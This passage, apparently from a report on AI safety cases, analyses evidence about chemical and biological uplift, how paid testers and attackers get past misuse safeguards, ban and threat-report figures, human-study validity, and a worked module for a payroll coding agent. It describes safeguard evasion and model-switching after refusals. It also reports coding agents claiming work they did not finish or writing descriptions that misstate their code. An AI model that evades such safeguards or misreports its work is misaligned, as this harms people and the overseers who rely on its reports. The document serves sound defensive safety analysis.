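The review agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Most of it came from red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model and judged what they received. The exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed uplift towards chemical weapons. If three independent, randomly chosen experts all found no serious uplift, up to 63 per cent of comparable experts could still find it, at 95 per cent confidence. With eight experts, up to 31 per cent could. Red-teaming also lacks a control group, so an expert has to guess what a team could have achieved without the model.

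Automated tests are cheaper to repeat, but according to the review, one of them may not have given the model enough resources. The review estimates that human participants in a task on designing genetic sequences received two to ten times the resources the model did. If more computing would have raised the model's score, the test understated its ability. The review also criticizes Anthropic for not having a third party check its chemical and biological conclusions, although outsiders had examined other risks.

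Anthropic also argues by comparison with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 places that model below CB-2 by comparison with Mythos 5. This avoids repeating every test, but an error in the stronger model's assessment would carry over to every model assessed by comparison with it. The comparison also has to cover the specific abilities that matter for H, because a model can be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

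Since February 2026, Anthropic has supplemented its system cards with risk reports, which cover more than a single model's abilities and which it expects to publish every three to six months. A risk report could include the results of a trial so long that finishing it before a release would delay the release. The developer could also use such a trial to learn how automated scores translate into human uplift, and then estimate U for later models from their scores alone. Existing trials suggest that it would need a separate conversion factor for each skill level and kind of task. Models that did very well on biology tests gave novices little measurable advantage in the laboratory, but the same generation of models more than tripled novices' accuracy on tasks done at a computer. The developer would also have to check that the factors still held as people learned to use the models better.

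## Claims about how malicious users behave once a model is released

Once a developer can no longer claim that its model gives little uplift, it needs a case built on safeguards, as Google DeepMind also argues in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). That case depends on how malicious users behave. A safeguard that takes a week to get around stops someone who gives up after a day, but not someone who is prepared to spend six months.

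The module would need to say how many people seriously try to cause a harm H with the model, how long they persist, whether they move to another model and how quickly the developer finds them. For a chat service with free accounts, part of the claim might read:

*No more than 100 people a year make a serious attempt at H using the model. No more than 8 per cent of them persist long enough to get useful help.*

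The numbers are invented, and no frontier developer is known to have published a claim of this kind with evidence for it.

### From testers' effort to attackers' effort

The most detailed published argument of this type is Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer trains the assistant to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses and updates its defences daily. The developer's top-level claim is that the expected harm stays below a threshold T.

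The argument turns testers' effort into an estimate of risk in five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to H.
2. The developer pays testers to get answers to these requests despite the safeguards. It records how long they take and scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards.
3. The developer does not ban these testers, so that they can keep working. It adds the time a ban would have cost them, which a separate team measures.
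4. The developer combines the testers' results into one curve, E(r), the time a person needs to spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.
5. It uses this curve to adjust the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The adjustment in the last step is:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days

Q is the number of requests a person makes each day. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day, so the work takes 20 days. If the testers' results imply that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The effect on risk depends on how long attackers are willing to continue. If 60 per cent would spend 20 days and only 10 per cent would spend 80, the safeguards cut the share who reach that chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent.

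The developer then averages the chance of success over everyone who tries and multiplies the average by the number of attempts a year and the damage each success would do. It repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long people keep trying.

### Whether paid testers behave like attackers

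The conversion from testers to attackers assumes that the testers are on average more competent than novice attackers and at least as well resourced and motivated. Clymer and colleagues support this on the grounds that the developer hires testers for their skill, pays them for success, excludes anyone with shares in the company and gives testers whatever information and resources an attacker would have. These measures concern only the testers, so the comparison also needs evidence about attackers.

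An average can hide the few people who evade the safeguards. If 50 testers all fail, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 6 per cent of similar people would succeed. If 10,000 such people tried after release, almost 600 could still succeed, and any one of them could publish their method. Others could then evade the safeguards as soon as they found the post. Clymer and colleagues expect this, so the developer they describe keeps testing after release and lets testers look for published weaknesses, as attackers would.

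Testers' effort is also hard to measure. When *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of filters against misuse, counts testing effort, it excludes participants whose requests the filters rarely blocked, because they may have joined for other reasons. Counting their requests would have made the safeguards look harder to defeat than they were.

Some differences between testers and real attackers make the estimate more cautious. For example, testers can choose the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious evaluation can "cry wolf" and burden a developer without good reason.

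A developer could test the premise by examining the accounts it bans. If banned users got useful answers in fewer hours than the testers needed, the premise would be false. Finding that they took at least as long would not prove it true, because the most skilful attackers are the least likely to be banned.

### Who attacks, how fast and with which safeguards

Clymer and colleagues' case also assumes that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, but developers have found a more varied group of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors, as well as five cases of biological research with possible military uses. The people in the biology cases were working scientists, so a case about novices would not cover them, though Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

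The imagined developer also has to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In Clymer and colleagues' example simulation, the safeguards suddenly fail completely and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, which leaves two months to notice the failure. They chose the one-month period arbitrarily and acknowledge it would be too slow for a harm that takes only a few days to cause. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user drafted a whole grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. No ban would have come in time to prevent that help, though writing an application is far from making a weapon.

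Developers can withdraw a model quickly if they have to. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an alleged way around their safeguards, and that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the same day. This is evidence that a developer can act within a day under a government order, but weaker evidence that one would act as quickly on its own estimate of risk and lose revenue by doing so.

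Another premise is that safeguards stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it by citing the developer's procedures and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But in 2026 Anthropic disclosed a lapse that came from inside the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The module would therefore have to count the developer's own contractors as users, along with customers of operators that drop their safeguards.

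### What happens when a model refuses

In Clymer and colleagues' model, an attacker who meets a refusal spends more time on evasion. Some people instead switch to other AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and later set the platform to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

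When malicious users switch to a rival's model, one developer's safety case can look better while the world becomes more dangerous. Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist without the developer's assistant, so a developer could pass their test because a rival has weak safeguards. The module should therefore report the total risk beside the risk the assistant adds. It should also list the strength of other companies' safeguards as an assumption, since the developer cannot guarantee it.

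People can also move to a weaker model from the same developer. Anthropic found a researcher who spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that subject on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is good evidence that the safeguards reduced the help, although it rests on Anthropic's own judgement.

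It is less clear why people choose one model over another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. OpenAI could not say why they had not used Chinese models. A module may therefore be wrong to assume that attackers always pick the most permissive model.

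### What bans and threat reports count

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans in each half-year. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in its next update. It reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Its July 2026 update reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many.

The number of banned accounts could have risen eightfold without misuse rising as much. The 2025 updates mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 updates also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries, so the later figures may cover more kinds of breach. One person can hold many accounts, and better detection raises the count even if behaviour stays the same. Anthropic overturned 1,700 of the 52,000 bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025, but this doesn't show how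 many bans were mistaken overall, because fewer than 4 per cent of banned accounts appealed.

Threat reports give more detail about fewer accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic scored how much AI helped each attacker, and rated 33 per cent as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period and 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They selected accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages describe only those accounts. Attackers' skill was also hard to infer from the number of attack techniques they used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 on average and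 the most skilled about 20.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million bans, January–June 2026 (Anthropic) | Accounts banned for breaking any of several policies | How many people were behind them, or how many sought serious harm |
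| 832 accounts (Guru and colleagues) | Accounts banned for cyber misuse, with enough detail to classify | How many attackers Anthropic missed |
| Five biology cases (Anthropic) | Cases chosen because they were notable | How common such cases are |
| About 35 research efforts in 30 days (Anthropic) | Projects linked to hostile states' institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science | Whether anyone intended harm |
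| More than 40 networks (OpenAI) | Groups that OpenAI disrupted and reported | How many people they included, or how many groups it did not find |

None of these figures includes undetected misuse. A developer that reports ten serious attempts in a year might have had ten if it detects every attempt, or 1,000 if it detects 1 per cent.

Cases first found outside the developer can help to estimate the share of misuse it detects. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which start with the victims of an attack. As with operators' incident reports, a developer could compare outside cases with its own detections. If its systems had already flagged 3 of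 30 outside cases, it would have some evidence that it finds about a tenth of misuse. It could also plant misuse in live traffic, as employers plant faults in the work that reviewers check, and count how much its investigators catch.

A claim about detection also needs a time limit. Anthropic reports that one criminal used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks, and the bird flu researcher also worked with Claude for weeks. These cases suggest that discovery can take far longer than the minutes developers quote for internal alerts, but a few notable cases are not enough to estimate an average or an upper bound.

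### Which number matters most

A small calculation shows how much the missing counts matter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures AI's effect on an attack's chance of success as a relative uplift. In that form, and with persistence included, the earlier sum for added successes becomes:

added successes a year = attempts a year × share who persist × share of those who would succeed without the model × (uplift − 1)

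The final term subtracts 1 to remove the successes that would have happened anyway. All the figures below are invented.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share who persist past the safeguards | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those who would succeed without the model | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Uplift | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

The middle values give 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.01 added successes a year, or one a century. The high values give 1.8 a year and the low values about one every 22,000 years, so the highest estimate is about 40,000 times the lowest.

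The number of attempts contributes most to this range. A perfect trial that measured uplift as exactly 2 would narrow the range from 40,000-fold to 10,000-fold, but an exact count of attempts would narrow it to 400-fold. If the factors vary independently, attempts account for about 63 per cent of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale and uplift for about 6 per cent. This ranking depends on the invented ranges. For a harm that nobody has ever caused, the success rate without the model could be just as uncertain as the number of attempts.

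The factors may also be correlated. People who persist are probably more capable than those who give up, so the success rate has to cover only those who persist. Attempts may increase when a weakness becomes public, although Clymer and colleagues' simulation assumes that they do not.

A developer that cannot count attempts can calculate how many its case allows. Suppose the limit is 0.05 added successes a year. The case then holds for up to 500 attempts at the middle values for the other factors, but only about 28 at the high values, which a cautious case should use. If the developer's best evidence supports an upper bound of 100 attempts, it has to reduce the share who persist from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent, the figure in the draft claim. To do that, it has to make persisting harder, which developers in 2026 have increasingly done by controlling who gets access.

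### Identity checks and restricted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified security professionals abilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove they work in defence. Individuals must pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, and may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Anthropic sends some cyber work that could serve attackers or defenders through its own Cyber Verification Program.

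Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with tighter restrictions on biology research questions that could serve medicine or weapons. After its five cases, it concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its classifier had allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins by design, because the same questions can help develop painkillers or poisons.

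Identity checks should lower several factors at once. They discourage some people from trying, and they make bans harder to evade because a banned person cannot simply open another account. They also let the developer count its users, which it cannot do on the free service. But the number of verified users is not evidence of their intentions. A scientist at a state laboratory may have a real passport, employer and research project and still intend to misuse the model. To test the checks, the developer could submit applications with false credentials and report how many it accepted, along with how often verified users later broke the rules.

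Restricted access also changes which attackers remain. Suppose a malicious verified expert has a 5 per cent chance of causing H without the model, and the model doubles that chance. One such person a year would add 0.05 expected successes, which equals the limit in the example. A claim about verified users therefore needs a much lower limit on how many of them may be malicious.

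## How far the results of a human study carry

Most of the figures about people that the module needs will come from studies of other people, often with an older model and in a quieter setting. Before the pharmacy chain uses such a figure, it has to show that the figure holds for its own staff and customers. Researchers call this a question of validity, the extent to which a study supports the conclusions drawn from it.

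### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the match between what a study measures and what the claim is about. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. With AI, they wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take, but took 19 per cent longer to finish. A study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a gain.

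Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the difference between the groups. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the control group could not access AI tools on the study's laptops, but four of its 76 members later said they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

A result has external validity if it carries over to other people, tasks and settings. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The result is therefore weak evidence about newcomers to small projects, whom AI might speed up a good deal.

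The pharmacists' miss rate involves no comparison between groups, so it depends mainly on construct and external validity. A limit on uplift also depends on internal validity, because it is a claim about what the model causes.

### What people who run these studies report

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, are the best account of how these studies go wrong in practice. The team approached 53 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed, whose studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Fourteen of the 16 worked in the United States. Only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about developers' studies of their own models, which matter most to a frontier safety case.

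Paskov and colleagues list nine problems and rate how specific each is to language models. Only one, that the model can change during the study, gets the top rating. One interviewee, planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that what appeared to be the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If all participants receive the new version at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result applies to a changing system rather than the version named in the safety case. If only some participants receive it, the comparison becomes less reliable. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the researchers added it. Only 11 per cent of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

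Control groups that already use AI are a more serious threat to a safety case, because they make uplift look smaller. Suppose that 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without the model and 30 per cent succeed with it, a relative uplift of 3. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, 15 per cent of the group will succeed and the trial will show an uplift of 2. A developer with a limit of 2.5 would then pass when it should fail. Search engines now build AI into their results, so control participants can break the rules by accident. Zhang and colleagues had their control group use a search tab without AI summaries.

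Users also get better with practice. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Hong and colleagues' data neither confirm nor refute this. In their cell culture task, people who used the models more had 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use might have nearly tripled the odds or reduced them.

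The last problem is that a study measures how well people use a model now, but a developer about to release the model needs to know how well they will use it over the next few years. An interviewee complained that people often conflate the two. A module can narrow the gap by testing people who already use AI heavily and by reporting the model's score without a user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model alone often scored higher than the novices who used it.

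### What the trial guidelines would require

Medicine has had CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, for decades, and an extension for AI added 14 items in 2020. Both assume a clinical setting and a treatment that stays the same. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological threats, does not cover trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, offers 33 guidelines meant to fill this gap.

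Before a trial, researchers would publish their plan, choose one main outcome, explain how they expect AI to affect it and test their methods on a small group. During the trial, they would track who uses AI and give the control group an interface that differs only in lacking it. Afterwards they would report the size of the effect with its uncertainty, list harms in each group, share data and code, and disclose who paid. The guidelines also supply a model sentence for results. For Hong and colleagues' trial it would read roughly as follows:

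*Among 153 novices, access to mid-2025 models changed the share who completed three core laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval about −9 to +6), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks. Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires further evidence.*

For a safety case, some guidelines matter more than others.

| Guideline | Why a safety case needs it |
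|---|---|
| Fix the main outcome in advance | A developer could otherwise pick the measure that shows the least risk |
| Define the population and the limits of the result | The people in the study have to match the people in the claim |
| Track who actually used AI | Hidden use by the control group makes uplift look smaller |
| Test whether a small effect is below a set limit | "No significant difference" does not show that an effect is small |
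| Report harms for each group | An average can hide a few people who come to serious harm |
| Disclose funding and conflicts of interest | Developers often pay for studies of their own models |

This ranking is a proposal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against adopting only part of the list, because strength on one point cannot make up for weakness on another. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

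Two of the guidelines need adjusting for safety cases. One is that researchers should have strong evidence, a p-value below 0.005, before they claim that AI has a new effect. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if AI made no difference.) This guards against false discoveries, but a safety case usually has to show that an effect is small. A developer that finds uplift with a p-value of 0.02 would miss the threshold and might wrongly treat the model as safe. The strict standard should apply instead to the developer's claim that uplift is below the limit. By that standard, the pharmacists would have to catch 528 out of 528 planted faults, instead of 299 out of 299, to support the claim that they miss fewer than 1 per cent.

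Under the other guideline, the main analysis compares all participants by assigned group, whether or not they used the AI. This keeps the comparison fair, but an attacker who has chosen to use a model will use it. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of Hong and colleagues' 39 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models learned to grow cells, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without. Among all participants, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. People who stay to the end may differ between groups, so the larger gap is weaker evidence that the models caused it. A cautious safety case would still report both gaps and use the larger one.

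The guidelines also give a reason to discount any single study. When researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half the original size. In the earlier example, an extra step in the pharmacy's app cut customers' acceptance of wrong answers from 60 to 45 per cent. If that result came from one study, the chain would be wise to assume that the step cuts acceptance only to about 53 per cent until somebody repeats the study.

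### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Asking people how AI affects their work would be much cheaper. Becker and colleagues tested how well this works with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers predicted the effect of AI beforehand and estimated it afterwards. The table shows their answers for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
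| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long each task took, and screen recordings provided a check. But a log records what happened, whereas estimating AI's effect requires a comparison with work the person never did. The developers forecast task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but their estimates of AI's effect had the wrong sign.

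The 19 per cent slowdown is out of date. METR (2026), the non-profit that ran the trial, repeated it from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the new trial left out tasks where AI would probably have helped most. The cut in developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made this worse.

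The follow-up did not measure the gap between belief and fact again, so nobody knows whether people still misjudge AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. They still seem to overestimate it. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

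How much such errors matter depends on the claim. If a developer argues that AI speeds up its research by no more than a certain amount, staff who overestimate the effect make the argument more cautious. If the pharmacy chain asks its pharmacists how carefully they read the drafts, an overestimate would make the service look safer than it is. METR's results do not show that pharmacists would overestimate, but the chain cannot rule it out. It could still ask in a survey which errors are hardest to spot, or whether staff ever approve drafts unread. An admission that they do would be useful because few people would invent one.

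### Combining trials with field data

Field data, which come from people's ordinary use of a system, avoid some of the problems of trials. They can cover every pharmacist and shop, and nobody has to agree to work without AI. But shops that chose to use the assistant may differ from those that did not, and logs do not show errors that nobody noticed.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Use in the pharmacy |
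|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | What a change causes | Small and slow; people may refuse to work without AI | Does a warning reduce accepted errors? |
| Staged roll-out | Effects on real staff and customers | The first shops may differ from the rest | Do dangerous replies rise with a new version? |
| Usage data | What everyone does, including rare situations | No comparison group | How many drafts does each pharmacist read an hour? |
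| Survey | Habits and reasons | Poor estimates of AI's effect | Which errors are hardest to spot? |

Among field data, staged roll-outs come closest to a trial. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in phases anyway, so a comparison would add little cost. The comparison is fair if something unrelated to the staff, such as the order in which an engineer reaches each town, determines which shops go first. If the keenest managers volunteer to go first, the results would reflect differences between managers as well as between models.

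Trials and field data are most useful together when each supplies what the other lacks. The chain could test pharmacists at several workloads and then use its logs to find out how often each workload occurs. With invented figures:

| Drafts read per hour | Miss rate in the trial | Share of drafts in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 1% | 80% |
| 31 to 45 | 4% | 15% |
| More than 45 | 15% | 5% |

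The overall miss rate is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 15, or 2.15 per cent. A trial at the official limit of 30 drafts an hour would have given a miss rate of 1 per cent. The busiest hours contain a twentieth of the drafts but about a third of the missed faults. Calculating this requires both the miss rates from the trial and the logs of how often staff exceed the limit.

This calculation assumes that workload is the only relevant difference between the trial and the shops. If new staff work alone during the busiest hours, the real figure is higher. Planting a few faults during those hours would test the assumption.

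### When a result expires

The safety case cannot rely on an expired result until somebody repeats the study or shows that nothing important has changed. The table gives proposed rules for which changes should make a result expire. No developer is known to have published such rules for evidence about people.

| Change | Example | Results that expire |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version, or new filters or instructions | Every figure that depends on the model's errors or abilities |
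| Interface | The app starts to cite sources, or gains an "approve all" button | Acceptance rates and miss rates |
| Population | Counter staff review drafts, or the app admits teenagers | Any claim that covers the new group |
| Workload | Pharmacists read more drafts an hour than in the trial | The miss rate above the tested range |
| Practice | Customers have used the app for a year, participants for a week | Acceptance rates and uplift |
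| Alternatives | A better free model appears | Uplift over other available tools |

The chain should withdraw the result before investigating, because the direction of the change's effect is hard to predict. Part of the result can still hold, though. If counter staff take over some reviews, the miss rate for pharmacists still applies to the drafts that pharmacists read.

Practice and alternatives change gradually, so study results that depend on them need an expiry date instead of a trigger. The chain can set the date by repeating a measurement. Suppose customers of the direct service accept 60 per cent of wrong answers on 1 March and 66 per cent on 1 June, and the limit in the safety case is 75 per cent. At 2 points a month, acceptance reaches the limit in mid-October, so a new study that takes three months has to start by mid-July. Two measurements give only a rough trend, so the chain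 should plan for the fastest rise consistent with the data.

Studies of people often take longer than the time between model releases. Hong and colleagues' paper appeared almost eight months after their trial began, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that such studies can take months to plan and run. Over the twelve months from May 2025, when Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, it published system cards for at least three more of its leading models: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. At one release every four months, a study that took as long as Hong and colleagues' would describe a model two releases old when it was published. Interviews about this problem also took months to publish. Paskov and colleagues held them in July and August 2025, and RAND first published the results in March 2026 as a working paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*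 (2026).

Some studies are faster. Becker and colleagues' trial ran from February to June 2025, and their paper appeared in July. A planted-fault trial needs only a few weeks of reviewers' time. Recruitment can be the slowest part when participants need particular skills. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 invitations and 2,000 registrations for a study of a pre-release model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with 527 usable red teams left after manual vetting. A developer could keep a pool of vetted volunteers between releases, but it would need to keep replacing some of them, because people who take part in every study become unusually good at the tasks.

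The simpler solution for an operator is to stay on the version it tested. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study. A developer launching a new model does not have that option. Unless it ran the study on the new model before release, its evidence about how people behave comes from an earlier model. It then has to show that the difference between the models does not matter, or write the launch case as if users accept every error and reviewers catch none, and relax those assumptions as results come in.

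## A worked module for one deployment

An operator that keeps using the model version it tested can write a narrower module than a developer launching a new model. Suppose a company with 200 engineers runs payroll software for other businesses. Its engineers use a coding agent to change live systems, such as the database that holds employees' bank details. The agent proposes a change, automated checks examine it, and an engineer approves or rejects it. The company, its module and its figures are invented, but the published evidence cited alongside them is real.

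*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains the closest precedent, a worked safety case for RobotCorp, an invented company that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 as a coding agent. One of its claims is that the agent does not weaken the evidence for safety by helping to produce it, for instance by writing test files or describing its own changes. Another is that the agent has no permission to alter the safety case or the review and decision processes. The payroll company could adopt both claims, and its module would form part of the whole-system argument that Habli and colleagues describe.

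### The top claim and its contract

The top claim might read:

*Between 1 January and 30 June, 200 trained engineers employed by the company use version 3 of the agent to change its live payroll systems. The agent proposes no more than 1,000 changes a day and cannot apply any of them. Automated checks examine each change, and an engineer who did not start the task then approves or rejects it. Under these conditions, harmful changes reach the live systems at an average rate of no more than two a year.*

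A change is harmful if it exposes or destroys customers' records or delays people's pay by a day or more. Contractors and engineers who have not finished their training fall outside the population, so they cannot approve changes.

As in any contract between modules, other parts of the safety case have to prove what this one takes for granted.

| Assumption | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 5,000 of the changes the agent writes is harmful | The team that tests the model |
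| The checks let through at most 10 per cent of harmful changes | The team that runs the checks |
| The agent cannot apply or approve a change, or alter the checks, the approval records or the safety case | The security team |
| A new change reaches at most 5 per cent of customers in its first hour | The team that runs the servers |
| The model version and the tool's settings stay fixed | The agent's supplier, by contract |

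The fourth assumption is there because the top claim limits the number of harmful changes but not their size, and one faulty change can do great damage within an hour, as one did at Knight Capital.

In return, the module guarantees three figures. At most 1 in 10,000 of the changes that engineers send to the checks is harmful. Engineers approve at most 30 per cent of the harmful changes that the checks let through. Insiders who misuse the agent add at most 0.02 harmful changes a year, assuming that a fifth of their attempts would have succeeded without it. Six sub-claims support these guarantees:

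- Operator: every change to the live systems has the recorded approval of an engineer who did not start the task, and no engineer approves more than ten changes a day.
- Reliance: engineers who start a task send on at most half of the harmful changes that the agent writes for them.
- Influence: engineers approve a harmful change at most 15 percentage points more often when the agent's description argues for it than when they see a neutral description.
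- Reviewers: in ordinary work, engineers approve at most 30 per cent of the harmful changes that the checks have let through.
- Uplift: an engineer who sets out to damage the live systems succeeds at most twice as often with the agent as without it.
- Misuse by insiders: at most one engineer in ten years makes a serious attempt, and nobody can approve a change from a task they started.

Applying the reliance claim lowers the agent's rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. If engineers sent on everything the agent wrote, the rate would stay at 1 in 5,000 and every later figure would double.

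### The evidence for each sub-claim

The company could prove the operator claim from its own records, and developers' habits elsewhere are a reason to check it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes, and only 20 per cent said they logged or audited what their agents did. Developers of safety-critical systems approved actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action surveyed. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey indicates which practices are common but doesn't give reliable rates.

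Engineers can also switch approval off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users of its coding agent had bypassed permission prompts or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). The payroll company would therefore need to enforce approval on its own servers, where an engineer's settings have no effect.

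The nearest evidence on reliance is an experiment, described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of respondents said they often met agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Neither study measured what share of harmful work engineers pass on.

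The agent influences reviewers mainly through its descriptions of its own changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 changes that agents submitted to open-source projects. The description clearly did not match the code in 406 of them, or 1.7 per cent. Among the mismatches they classified by hand, the most common kind was a claimed change that was missing from the code. Projects accepted 28.3 per cent of the mismatched changes and 80.0 per cent of the others.

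This is mildly reassuring, but missing work is easy to notice. A description that is accurate about everything except one harmful line in the change would probably get past a reviewer. It would also get past Gong and colleagues' automatic score, which relies on signals such as whether the file types in the description match the actual files.

Anthropic has published the closest evidence on reviewers. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 95 per cent.

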